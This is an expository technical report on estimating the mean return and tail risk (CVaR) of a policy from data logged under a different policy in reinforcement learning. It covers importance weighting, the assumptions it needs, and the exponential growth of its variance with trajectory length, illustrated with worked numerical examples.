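# Off-policy risk evaluation in reinforcement learning and its dependence on importance weighting

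## What off-policy risk evaluation asks

Off-policy risk evaluation is the problem of estimating how well, and how badly, a decision-making rule would perform, using only data collected under a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about choosing actions to collect reward over time, and it takes many of its methods from statistics and financial risk management. For example, a hospital may want to know how a new dosing rule would affect its patients when it only has records from the old rule. It will want to know the average outcome, and probably also the outcome for the tenth of patients who fare worst. The new rule could improve one and worsen the other.

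### Policies, trajectories and returns

A *policy* is a rule that maps the current *state*, a description of the situation, to probabilities over the available *actions*. The notation $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each action produces a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. In a medical example from *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Leqi and colleagues, 2021), the state consists of vital signs and lab tests, the actions are the available treatments, and the reward measures the patient's health or response to treatment.

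Decisions often come in sequence. One full run of states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, $H$. Adding up the rewards gives the *return*:

$$G = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,h-1} r_h$$

Here $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (γ = 1 counts them all equally). The case of a single decision, $H = 1$, is called the contextual bandit. Much of the theory starts there because no later state depends on the choice.

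A longer example comes from Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. A language model shops on a test website called WebShop. At each step it receives the current page and the shopping instruction, and it answers with a text command, such as a search or a click on the "buy now" button. The site sends back the next page, a reward and a signal that shows whether the episode is over. The language model is the policy, and one shopping session is one trajectory. (The model sees a page and never the site's full internal state, so Liu and colleagues speak of "observations". The distinction matters for some proofs and not for the basic idea.)

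Every off-policy problem involves two policies. The *target policy*, π, is the one being evaluated, and the *behaviour policy*, β, is the one that collected the data. If they were the same, π could easily be evaluated by averaging the recorded returns. When they differ, the data contain only the consequences of β's choices. For example, if β chose one drug for a patient, there is no record of what the other drug would have done.

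### Reasons not to run the policy

The obvious way to evaluate a policy is to run it and observe the results, which is called *on-policy evaluation*. This is the better method where it is practical, and off-policy evaluation is a substitute for it. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives clinical trials and autonomous driving as cases where a live test can be costly, dangerous or unethical.

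In medicine, a new dosing rule might harm the first patients who receive it, while the hospital already has years of charts from the old rule. Payment and lending rules raise a similar problem. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) points out that a lender's old rule may have used race or gender in ways the law no longer allows. The lender then has to judge a new rule on data from a rule it could not lawfully run again.

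Every live test of a new AI agent uses up paid computing and may have side effects that nobody can undo, as Liu and colleagues note. The agent might, for example, place a wrong order or delete a file. For ordinary chat models, the expensive part is human judgment. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, consider a developer who wants to evaluate a new model but has human ratings only for an older model's answers. The new model can safely generate any number of answers, but the developer lacks people to score them.

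*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, mentions off-policy estimation in its discussion of safe exploration. It presents the method as a way to make policy updates that are good with high probability, and cites 2015 work by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh.

### The distribution of returns

Most work on off-policy evaluation estimates only the mean return. That is enough if the policy will run many thousands of times and the good runs can make up for the bad ones, but often they cannot. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) gives the example of a knee replacement. A patient hopes to have the operation only once, and so has reason to care about the whole spread of results. Chandak and colleagues suggest the median for online recommendation, where the data are noisy, and the variance for robots and self-driving cars, where people want predictable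 behaviour.

All of these numbers come from one object, the *cumulative distribution function* (CDF) of the return. For each value $t$ it gives the probability that the return is at most $t$:

$$F_\pi(t) = \Pr(G_\pi \le t)$$

The subscript is needed because the CDF depends on the policy as well as the environment. A *risk measure* is any number computed from the whole distribution of returns, so two policies with the same CDF have the same value under every risk measure.

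A *quantile* at level α is the smallest return that the policy stays at or below with probability at least α:

$$q_\alpha = \inf\{\,t : F_\pi(t) \ge \alpha\,\}$$

The median is the quantile at 50%. In finance, the same number with its sign reversed goes by the name "value at risk".

The *variance* is the average squared distance between the return and its own mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[(G_\pi - \mathbb{E}[G_\pi])^2\big]$$

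It treats a surprisingly good run exactly like a surprisingly bad one, which makes it an awkward measure of danger.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. The formula averages all the quantiles from 0 up to α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u \, du$$

In *Expected Shortfall* (2001), Acerbi and Tasche call this form the most fundamental, though they add a minus sign to turn a low return into a positive loss. Their *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002) shows that "expected shortfall" and CVaR are two names for the same quantity. They criticize value at risk because it gives the smallest loss among the worst cases, so it stays the same however severe the other losses in that group become.

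Conventions differ between fields. In this report, higher returns are better, and CVaR at 10% is the average of the worst tenth of returns, so a higher CVaR is also better. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) instead treats outcomes as losses, so larger ones are worse, and its level δ leaves a tail of size 1 − δ. A CVaR at level 0.9 in that paper corresponds to a CVaR at 10% here, with the sign reversed.

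### A two-action example

The simplest useful example has one state, one decision and two actions. Action A returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Action B always returns 4. A is like a treatment that usually works very well but sometimes does nothing, and B is like one that always helps a little. The behaviour policy picks each action with probability 0.5. The target policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1.

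Only three returns are possible. Under the target policy, a return of 0 has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a return of 4 has probability 0.10, and a return of 10 has the remaining 0.81. Under the behaviour policy, the corresponding probabilities are 0.05, 0.50 and 0.45.

| | Behaviour policy β | Target policy π |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of return 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Probability of return 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
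| Probability of return 10 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Variance | 10.75 | 10.35 |
| 10% quantile | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR at 10% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The target policy has a much better mean but a worse CVaR. Its worst tenth of outcomes consists of all the zeros, with probability 0.09, plus 0.01 from the fours, so the average is (0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 4) / 0.10 = 0.4. For the behaviour policy, the worst tenth is half zeros and half fours, which gives 2.0. Someone who expects to make this choice a million times should prefer the target policy, but someone who makes it once and cannot tolerate a zero may reasonably prefer the behaviour policy. Choosing B every time would suit that person better still, because it has a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 4 at every level.

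The other two measures do poorly here. The 10% quantile is 4 for both policies, although one of them produces nearly twice as many zeros. The variance is slightly lower for the target policy, so anyone who used variance to measure danger would call that policy safer.

CVaR has a weakness of its own, which is that the answer depends on α. At 5% both policies score 0, since each produces zeros at least that often. At 10% the behaviour policy is ahead. The lead changes hands at about 22%, and at 25% the target policy wins by 4.0 to 3.2. At 100% CVaR is simply the mean. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves a result that explains part of this pattern. Write $x^*$ for the best attainable return. If the chance of falling short of $x^*$ is below α, then

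$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}[G] - (1-\alpha)\,x^*}{\alpha}$$

and CVaR has nothing to add to the mean. In the example this holds for both policies once α exceeds 0.55, and from there on the two measures must rank the policies the same way. So mean and risk can disagree only if α is small enough, relative to how often things go wrong. An evaluator has to choose α before looking at the results, and the choice is a judgment about which bad outcomes matter.

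Many texts describe CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile, which is correct for a continuous distribution but wrong when many outcomes tie at the quantile, as the fours do here. Outcomes at or below 4 make up 19% of the target policy's distribution and 55% of the behaviour policy's, so this definition averages over too many of them and gives 2.1 for the target policy and 3.6 for the behaviour policy. The formula that Chandak and colleagues print for their CVaR estimate adds up the same outcomes and then divides by α. On the true distributions of the example, it gives 4.0 for the target policy and 20 for the behaviour policy, which is twice the highest possible return. Acerbi and Tasche avoid the problem by subtracting the surplus probability at the quantile, which gives the correct values of 0.4 and 2.0. Ties are common in practice, since a task that an agent either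 completes or fails has only two possible returns.

### The claim about importance weighting

Now suppose that an evaluator has never run the target policy π and has only a log of 1,000 decisions by the behaviour policy β. About 500 of them are A, of which about 50 returned 0, and the other 500 or so are B. Computed directly from the log, the mean is near 6.5 and the CVaR near 2.0. These estimates are right for β, but they make π look worse on average and a good deal safer than it is.

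The standard correction is importance weighting, which weights each recorded outcome by how much more or less likely the target policy π was to produce it than the behaviour policy β. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, 2019) traces the first off-policy evaluation methods to importance weighting, in work by Precup and colleagues from 2000. Chandak and colleagues extend it from the mean to the whole CDF. They acknowledge that their method requires β's action probabilities, that β must have had a real chance of producing whatever π would produce, and that the method's variance grows exponentially with the horizon.

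This report therefore examines the claim that off-policy risk evaluation depends on importance weighting, in the sense that the weights make the estimates possible and are also the main source of their error. Some researchers would dispute the first part. Liu and colleagues learn a model of the environment from the log and let the new agent act inside it, without weighting the results. Xiang and colleagues also drop the ratio of probabilities, but they still reweight the old human ratings by how close in meaning the rated answers are to the new model's answers. Both papers present these recent methods as a way to avoid weights that become unstable on long trajectories or long texts.

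Some of the error that people blame on the weights may come from a shortage of data. If the behaviour policy had never picked A, no method could learn from the log that A returns 0 one time in ten. An estimator without weights would still produce a number, but that number would be a guess. For each result, it is therefore worth asking whether the weights caused the error or only revealed the shortage.

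This report covers proofs first, because they make their assumptions explicit. It then turns to controlled experiments in simulators and with language models, where the experimenter knows the target policy's true performance and can measure the estimation error directly. It ends with field data from commercial logs and then hospital records, where errors have real consequences and the true performance is much harder to determine.

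## How importance weighting works and what it assumes

Importance weighting adjusts how much each logged trajectory counts, so a trajectory that π would produce twice as often as β counts double. An evaluator can compute these weights without knowing how the environment works.

### The identity

Write τ for a trajectory, $G(\tau)$ for its return and $\Pr_\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that π produces it. The mean return of π is a sum over all possible trajectories. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\Pr_\beta(\tau)$ leaves the sum unchanged, as long as β could have produced every trajectory that π could:

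$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum_\tau \Pr_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \sum_\tau \Pr_\beta(\tau)\,\frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_\beta(\tau)}\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over trajectories that β produces, and the log is a sample of those trajectories. The ratio $w(\tau)$ is the importance weight.

This ratio looks impossible to compute, because the probability of a trajectory depends on things that nobody knows, such as how a patient will respond to a drug. Writing the probability out in full shows why the problem goes away. A trajectory starts in some state $s_1$. At each step the policy picks an action, and the environment answers with a reward and a next state:

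$$\Pr_\pi(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\; p(r_h, s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$$

The probability under β has the same factors, with β in place of π. Every factor $p$ therefore appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_\beta(\tau)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\beta(a_h \mid s_h)}$$

The importance weight depends only on the policies' action probabilities. For an agent that shops on a website, the evaluator needs to know how likely each policy was to issue each recorded command, but not how the site decides which page to send back.

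The cancellation also holds when the policies act on observations that reveal only part of the state, as Thomas (2015) proves in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The chance of each observation given the hidden state is one more factor that both policies share, so it cancels too. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this works because the method ignores states entirely and treats the data as a tree of branching trajectories, which is also why its variance can grow so fast with the horizon.

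The weights average 1 under β, since summing $\Pr_\beta(\tau)\,w(\tau)$ over all trajectories gives the total probability under π. In the two-action example, an A has weight 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a B has weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and β picks each half the time. If the same choice came up twice in a row, the four possible sequences would have weights 3.24, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.04, which again average 1. The derivation also holds when $G$ is any function of the trajectory, not only the return. If $G$ equals 1 when the return falls below some threshold and 0 otherwise, the same method estimates the probability of a return below that threshold, which extends it from means to risk.

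### Where the idea came from

The method is older than the 1978 econometrics paper that many accounts credit for it. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the formula in a June 1949 report by Herman Kahn, one of a group of scientists calculating how neutrons and gamma rays weaken as they pass through thick shields. Few simulated particles reach the far side of a thick shield, so it helps to simulate more of the ones that might and then correct for the oversampling. Gerald Goertzel described the same idea a week later as "quota sampling" and, by Kahn's account, also suggested the name "importance sampling". W. Edwards Deming pointed out at the time that survey statisticians had been doing something similar for years.

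In this early work, importance sampling was a way to reduce variance. Hammersley and Handscomb still presented it that way in 1964, according to *Computing Bayes* (2022), a history of Bayesian computation. Kloek and van Dijk (1978), in *Bayesian Estimates of Equation System Parameters*, instead used it to estimate averages over a probability distribution for an economic model's parameters, because drawing from that distribution directly was hard. They drew from a more convenient distribution, the "importance function", and estimated each average as a ratio of two weighted sums. They warned that if the importance function is badly chosen, the answer can rest on very few of several thousand draws. They recommended choosing one close to the target distribution and, if the first round was too imprecise, using its results to build a better one for a second round.

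Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) brought the technique into reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, though they mention an earlier weighted method that Sutton and Barto briefly described in 1998. The mathematics is the same as in 1949, but Kahn could choose his sampling distribution, and Kloek and van Dijk could improve theirs. An evaluator working from a hospital's records is worse off, because they have to accept whatever β was, and whoever designed β was trying to treat patients. Importance weighting can then easily increase the variance it was meant to reduce.

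### Ten records and four estimators

Suppose the log from the two-action example has only ten records. β picked A six times, receiving a return of 10 five times and 0 once. It picked B four times, receiving 4 each time. The plain average of the ten returns is 6.6, close to β's true mean of 6.5 and far from π's 8.5.

The *full-trajectory* estimator averages the weighted returns of the $n$ recorded trajectories:

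$$\hat V_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

On the ten records this gives (5 × 1.8 × 10 + 1 × 1.8 × 0 + 4 × 0.2 × 4) / 10 = 9.32. The estimate is too high mainly because β picked A six times instead of the expected five. As a result, the weights in this log average 1.16 instead of 1, which inflates the estimate in proportion.

The identity guarantees that the full-trajectory estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the logs β could have produced equals the true value at any sample size. It is also *consistent*, meaning that it converges to the true value as the log grows, because it averages independent terms that each have the right mean. Thomas extends the proof to logs that several behaviour policies produced, which is the usual case when a company keeps updating its system. The estimator then weights each record using the probabilities of the policy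 that generated it, and those probabilities must stay above some fixed minimum for every action that π may take.

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true value most of the time. In one of Thomas's simulations, an agent crosses a small grid of squares in at most 100 steps, and β moves at random. The target policy's true value is 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of 500,000 weighted returns was also 0.900, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68.3. An estimate from only a few trajectories would usually be far too low, and occasionally far too high.

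The *weighted* estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here the weighted estimate is 93.2 / 11.6 = 8.03. Dividing by 11.6 removes the error caused by the extra A. The remaining error comes from the single zero among the six As, a failure rate of 17% where the true rate is 10%, and no reweighting can fix that. The weighted estimate also always lies between the smallest and largest recorded returns, whereas the full-trajectory estimate can fall outside that range. For example, with seven As that all returned 10 and three Bs, the full-trajectory estimate would be 12.84, although no return can exceed 10.

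The weighted estimator is biased towards the expected return under β. With one record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded return, which averages 6.5. The expected estimate is 7.5 with two records and 8.41 with ten. The estimator is consistent because the average weight converges to 1 as the number of records grows, so the two estimators agree in the limit.

A third estimator, the *per-decision* one, matters only when there are several steps. An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so weighting an early reward by the ratios of later actions only adds noise. Precup and colleagues therefore weight each reward by the ratios up to its own step:

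$$\hat V_{\text{per-decision}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,h-1}\, r_{i,h}\prod_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\beta(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}$$

(Their own formula starts the product one action later, because they estimate the value of a given first action.) Suppose a trajectory has action A, with a reward of 10, and then action B, with a reward of 4. The full-trajectory estimator multiplies the total of 14 by 0.36. The per-decision estimator multiplies the 10 by 1.8 and only the 4 by 0.36. Dropping the later ratios keeps the estimate unbiased and consistent, because their expected value is 1 whatever has happened so far.

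On Thomas's grid the improvement was large. The per-decision estimates from single trajectories ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6, where the full-trajectory ones had ranged from 0 to 68. However, two things limit the gain:

- If the only reward comes at the end, as for an agent that either completes a task or fails, every ratio applies to it and the two estimators are identical.
- The method needs a return that splits into separate rewards. Whether a return falls below a threshold generally depends on all the rewards together, so estimates of the CDF or of CVaR have to use the full product.

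Precup and colleagues combined both improvements in a weighted per-decision estimator, which divides the whole double sum by the discounted sum of all the weights. They stated that it was consistent, but Thomas showed that it is not. If π and β are the same policy and γ = 1, every weight is 1, so the formula divides the total reward by the total number of steps and converges to the reward per step. For a 100-step task, that is a hundredth of the right answer. Thomas's replacement normalises the weights separately at each step and is consistent. The flaw may also explain why the weighted per-decision estimator performed fairly poorly in the 2000 paper's tests on 100 randomly generated problems. This surprised Precup and colleagues, since the ordinary weighted estimator had done much better than the unweighted one.

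The *clipped* estimator caps each weight at some constant $c$:

$$\hat V_{\text{clipped}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(w_i, c)\,G_i$$

*Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) explains that weights are clipped, or capped, because actions β rarely took are a primary source of very large weights. In the example, a cap of 1.5 gives an estimate of 7.82 on the ten records. The expected value of this estimate is 7.15 however many records there are, so a fixed cap below the largest weight makes the estimator biased and inconsistent. If the cap rises as the log grows, the estimator becomes consistent, because the cap eventually exceeds every weight and has no effect. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) develops exponential smoothing as another way to shrink the weights.

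The direction of the clipping error depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Suppose the evaluator scores the same problem as a shortfall from 10, so that A returns 0 or −10 and B returns −6. The true mean is now −1.5, and clipping at 1.5 gives −1.35 in expectation. Clipping previously made the policy look worse than it is, but now makes it look better than it is, because it shrinks the weight on the failures. The full-trajectory estimator has a milder version of this problem. Adding 10 to every return raises its estimate on this log by 11.6, because it multiplies the 10 by the average weight, while the weighted estimate rises by exactly 10. Thomas ran into this problem on the grid, where shifting the rewards so that none was negative, as his confidence bounds required, raised the largest per-decision estimate from 1.6 to 60.5.

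The example is small enough to calculate each estimator's exact average behaviour over all possible logs of ten records. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared distance from 8.5.

| Estimator | This log | Expected value, ten records | Typical error, ten records | Limit with unlimited records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.60 | 6.50 | 2.25 | 6.50 |
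| Full-trajectory | 9.32 | 8.50 | 2.72 | 8.50 |
| Weighted | 8.03 | 8.41 | 1.29 | 8.50 |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 7.82 | 7.15 | 2.62 | 7.15 |

The plain average, which makes no correction, has a smaller typical error than the unbiased estimator until there are 16 records. It then loses that advantage because its bias does not shrink as records are added, while the unbiased estimator's variance does. This is a mild case, with one decision and no weight above 1.8. The weighted estimator is clearly the best of the four here, and its bias at ten records is less than a tenth of its typical error.

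### What has to be true

The derivation used several assumptions, and the estimators give no warning when one of them fails.

**Known action probabilities.** The weights depend on the probability with which β took each recorded action. If β picked A half the time but the evaluator believes it was 60%, the weights become 1.5 and 0.25, and the full-trajectory estimate converges to 7.25 instead of 8.5. Errors multiply along a trajectory, so a sequence of ten As would get about a sixth of its proper weight.

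Some systems make these probabilities hard to obtain even in principle. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) considers a behaviour policy that can be sampled from but whose probabilities are not available. The "tree backup" method of Precup and colleagues (2000) does not need β's probabilities. It uses π's probabilities and its current value estimates for the actions β did not take, though it still needs β to keep trying every action in every state. On their 100 test problems, it had the lowest error in the medium and long run, and weighted importance sampling beat it only slightly when there were few episodes. Each problem had 100 states, and the method kept a separate value for each state and action, so these results are evidence about small problems and mean returns.

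Importance weighting assumes overlap, meaning that the behaviour policy β had some chance of taking every action that the target policy π may take. The strength of this condition varies between papers. Precup and colleagues require β to give every action a positive probability in every state, which allows the evaluation of any target policy. Thomas requires this only where π's own probability is positive. Chandak and colleagues require β's probability to stay above some fixed minimum for every action π might take, which also keeps the weights finite.

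Without overlap, more data does not help, as *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) points out. If β always picks B, every record has weight 0.1 and return 4. However many records there are, the full-trajectory estimate is 0.4 and the weighted estimate is 4, while the true value is still 8.5.

Thomas proves that if the quantity being averaged is never negative, missing overlap can only make the full-trajectory estimate too low on average, because the missing trajectories contribute nothing. Underestimating a mean return is cautious, so Thomas argues that his lower bounds stay valid without overlap. The weighted estimator has no such guarantee. In Thomas's counterexample, π produces two outcomes, worth 0 and 1, equally often, while β produces only the second. The true mean is 0.5, but the weighted estimate converges to 1.

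The same theorem applies to the probability of a disaster. That probability is the average of an indicator that equals 1 when the disaster happens and 0 otherwise, so the quantity being averaged is never negative. When overlap fails, the full-trajectory estimate of the probability is therefore too low on average, and the policy looks safer than it is. In the example where β always picks B, the estimated chance of a zero is 0%, but the true chance is 9%.

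The failure is hard to detect from the log alone, because every recorded action had a positive probability under β and so every recorded weight is finite. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* makes a related point about PPO, a popular training algorithm that clips these probability ratios. The clipping applies only to the sampled actions and does not ensure overlap for the resulting policy. The average weight is a partial check. It should be near 1 and here is 0.1, but an average far below 1 can also mean that the log is too short to contain the rare trajectories with large weights. It is better to prevent the problem when collecting the data. Jiang and Xie note that systems which make one-off decisions often include a small amount of uniformly random choice for this reason.

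Estimators that drop the weights still need overlap. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* observes that weak overlap raises both the variance of weighted estimates and the extrapolation error of regression-based estimates.

**An unchanged environment.** Importance weighting assumes that π will face the same environment as β, because the factors $p$ cancel only if they are the same in the numerator and denominator. Suppose A's success rate has dropped from 90% to 60% since the log ended, perhaps because the disease has become resistant to the drug. The true mean of π is now 5.8, but every correct calculation on the old log still converges to 8.5.

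Chandak and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommender system in which users' interests drifted over 1,000 episodes. Confidence bounds that assumed a fixed environment failed to contain the true distribution of future returns, and were badly off when the drift was fast. They suggest two repairs, each of which needs its own assumption. If an evaluator can assume that the old and new CDFs differ by at most ε at any point, widening the bounds by ε on each side is enough. In the drug example ε would have to be at least 0.27, which is large. Or, if the change is smooth, the evaluator can fit a trend to it and forecast.

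Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, lists a simpler condition that is easy to overlook. The recorded outcome has to be the outcome of the recorded action. If the chart shows drug A but the patient never took it, the weight corrects for the wrong thing. (The name for this condition in economics is "consistency", which has nothing to do with the consistency of an estimator.)

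**No hidden cause.** The last assumption is that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "no unmeasured confounder" and treats it as the justification for off-policy learning in general. A variation on the example shows how much this assumption can matter for risk.

Suppose half the patients are mild cases and half are severe. Treatment A always works for mild cases and works 80% of the time for severe ones, so its overall success rate is still 90%. Treatment B returns 4 for everyone. The old rule, β, is a program that reads each patient's severity and gives A with probability 0.8 to mild cases and 0.2 to severe ones. The log does not include severity. An evaluator sees from the log that β picked A half the time, and uses the weights 1.8 and 0.2 as before.

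Most of the patients who got A had mild cases, so A failed in only 4% of its records. The estimated mean of π is 9.04, not far from the true 8.5. But the estimated chance of a zero is 3.6%, when the true chance is 9%, and the estimated CVaR at 10% is 2.56, when the true value is 0.4. The weights average exactly 1, so checking their average does not reveal the problem. More records from the same rule would only make the evaluator more confident in these estimates.

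*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one response, *sensitivity analysis*. The evaluator sets a limit on how strongly a hidden factor could influence the link between treatment and outcome, and the analysis returns a range of possible values for the policy. If the range is narrow, the estimate can be trusted despite the hidden factor. The evaluator must choose the limit by judgment because the data cannot confirm it.

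### What recorded probabilities can replace

There is a much better solution if the old program saved the probability that it used for each patient. Chandak and colleagues argue that with these numbers the evaluator does not need to observe everything that the behaviour policy observed. For one decision, let $u$ be the information that only β saw, and let $f$ be the outcome of interest:

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a\mid u)}\,f\right] = \sum_u p(u)\sum_a \beta(a\mid u)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a\mid u)}\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid u,a] = \sum_u p(u)\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathbb{E}[f\mid u,a]$$

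The right-hand side is the true value of π. The weight depends on the hidden information $u$ only through the number $\beta(a \mid u)$, which is in the log.

In the example, a mild patient who got A has a recorded probability of 0.8 and a weight of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. A severe patient who got A has a recorded probability of 0.2 and a weight of 4.5. Each severe case now counts four times as much as each mild one, a correction the evaluator could not make before. The estimated mean of 8.5 and the estimated 9% chance of a zero are both correct, even though the evaluator never learns who was severe. Chandak and colleagues prove the general result for many steps, including when π and β use different information. A lender whose old rule used race or gender can therefore evaluate a rule that ignores those attributes without having them in the data, provided the old system stored its approval probabilities.

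The argument has two limits. First, when a physician decides case by case, there is no probability to record, and estimating one afterwards from the chart reintroduces the hidden cause. Second, overlap must hold given all the information available to β, including what the log leaves out. If the old program had never given A to severe patients, the recorded probabilities would be accurate and none would be zero, but the weighted estimate of the mean would converge to the wrong value, 8.91.

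## Why the variance grows with the length of a trajectory

An importance-weighted estimate can be useless even when overlap is complete, the log contains β's exact probabilities and there are no hidden confounders. A trajectory's weight is a product with one factor for each step, so the weights spread out very fast as trajectories get longer. The estimate then depends, as on Thomas's grid, on how many of the rare trajectories with very large weights happen to be in the log.

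### The second moment of the weights

Write $v_\pi$ for the true mean return of π. For $n$ independent trajectories, the variance of the full-trajectory estimator is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{full}}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w^2 G^2\big] - v_\pi^2\Big)$$

If no return exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the first term is at most $M^2\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]$, where $\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]$ is the *second moment* of the weights, the average of their squares. This moment equals 1 when the two policies are the same and exceeds 1 otherwise.

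Since the weights average 1, their variance is the second moment minus 1. Statisticians know this number as the *chi-square divergence* between the two distributions of trajectories, an identity that Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, use to analyse training algorithms:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_\tau \frac{(\Pr_\pi(\tau)-\Pr_\beta(\tau))^2}{\Pr_\beta(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2] - 1$$

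The divergence is largest when π often produces trajectories that β rarely produces, because β's probability is in the denominator. Trajectories that are common under β but rare under π add much less to it.

In the two-action example, the weights are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and β picks each half the time. The second moment is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64. If the same choice comes up $H$ times and the policies choose afresh each time, the factors are independent and the second moments multiply:

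$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2] = 1.64^{H}$$

The second moment of the importance weight is about 141 for ten steps and about 19,800 for twenty. In a problem with many states, the one-step second moment varies from state to state. But if it is at least $c > 1$ in every state, the second moment for the whole trajectory is at least $c^H$. The growth is therefore exponential unless the policies agree in a good share of the states they visit.

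### Effective sample size

The second moment is easier to interpret as a loss of data. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[w^2]} \qquad\text{or, from the log itself,}\qquad \hat n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The formula on the right comes from the weighted estimator. If every return has the same variance σ², a weighted average with fixed weights $w_i$ has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, the same as a plain average of $\hat n_{\text{eff}}$ returns. For the ten earlier records, six As and four Bs, the formula on the right gives 11.6² / 19.6 = 6.9 and the one on the left gives 10 / 1.64 = 6.1.

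The table applies the left-hand formula to a log of 10,000 trajectories.

| Steps | Second moment | Effective sample size | All-A trajectories expected in the log | Share of π's trajectories that are all A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,098 | 5,000 | 90% |
| 5 | 11.9 | 843 | 313 | 59% |
| 10 | 141 | 71 | 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 19,800 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 12% |

Ten thousand logged trajectories have an effective sample size of about 71 when each has ten steps, and less than one when each has twenty. The last two columns show why. At twenty steps, 68% of the trajectories π produces have at most two Bs, but the log should contain only about two such trajectories. It will almost certainly contain no trajectory of twenty As, which would have a weight of about 127,000.

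The effective sample size computed from a log can therefore be far too high. A typical log of twenty-step trajectories has two with exactly two Bs and about eleven with three. Its weights give an effective sample size of about 8, roughly fifteen times the value given by the true second moment, because the log does not contain the trajectories with the largest weights. A low effective sample size is thus a reliable warning, but a high one may only mean that the large weights have not appeared yet.

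The effective sample size falls faster with trajectory length when the policies differ more at each step. If π picks A 55% of the time instead of 90%, the one-step second moment is only 1.01. A log of 10,000 trajectories then has an effective sample size of about 3,700 at a hundred steps and less than one at a thousand.

### Target policies that always pick the same action

A *deterministic* policy always takes the same action in a given state. Many learned policies are deterministic because training selects the action estimated to be best in each state.

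Suppose π always picks A. Then A has weight 2 and B has weight 0, so a single B anywhere sets the weight of the whole trajectory to zero. At ten steps, about 10 of the 10,000 trajectories survive, each with a weight of 1,024. At twenty steps, there is only about a 1% chance that even one survives. If none does, the full-trajectory estimate is 0 and the weighted estimate is 0 divided by 0. (The per-decision estimator can still use the rewards before the first mismatch, if there are any.)

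The effective sample size here is the number of trajectories in which the behaviour policy β takes π's action at every step. A β that usually agrees with π helps only when trajectories are short. If β takes π's action nine times out of ten, about 1,200 of 10,000 trajectories match π for twenty steps, but the expected number that match for a hundred steps is 0.27.

### Continuous actions and infinite variance

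So far every weight has had an upper limit, because β picked each action with a fixed positive probability. When the action is a continuous quantity, such as a dose or a steering angle, the weight is a ratio of probability densities and may have no upper limit, in which case the variance can be infinite after a single step.

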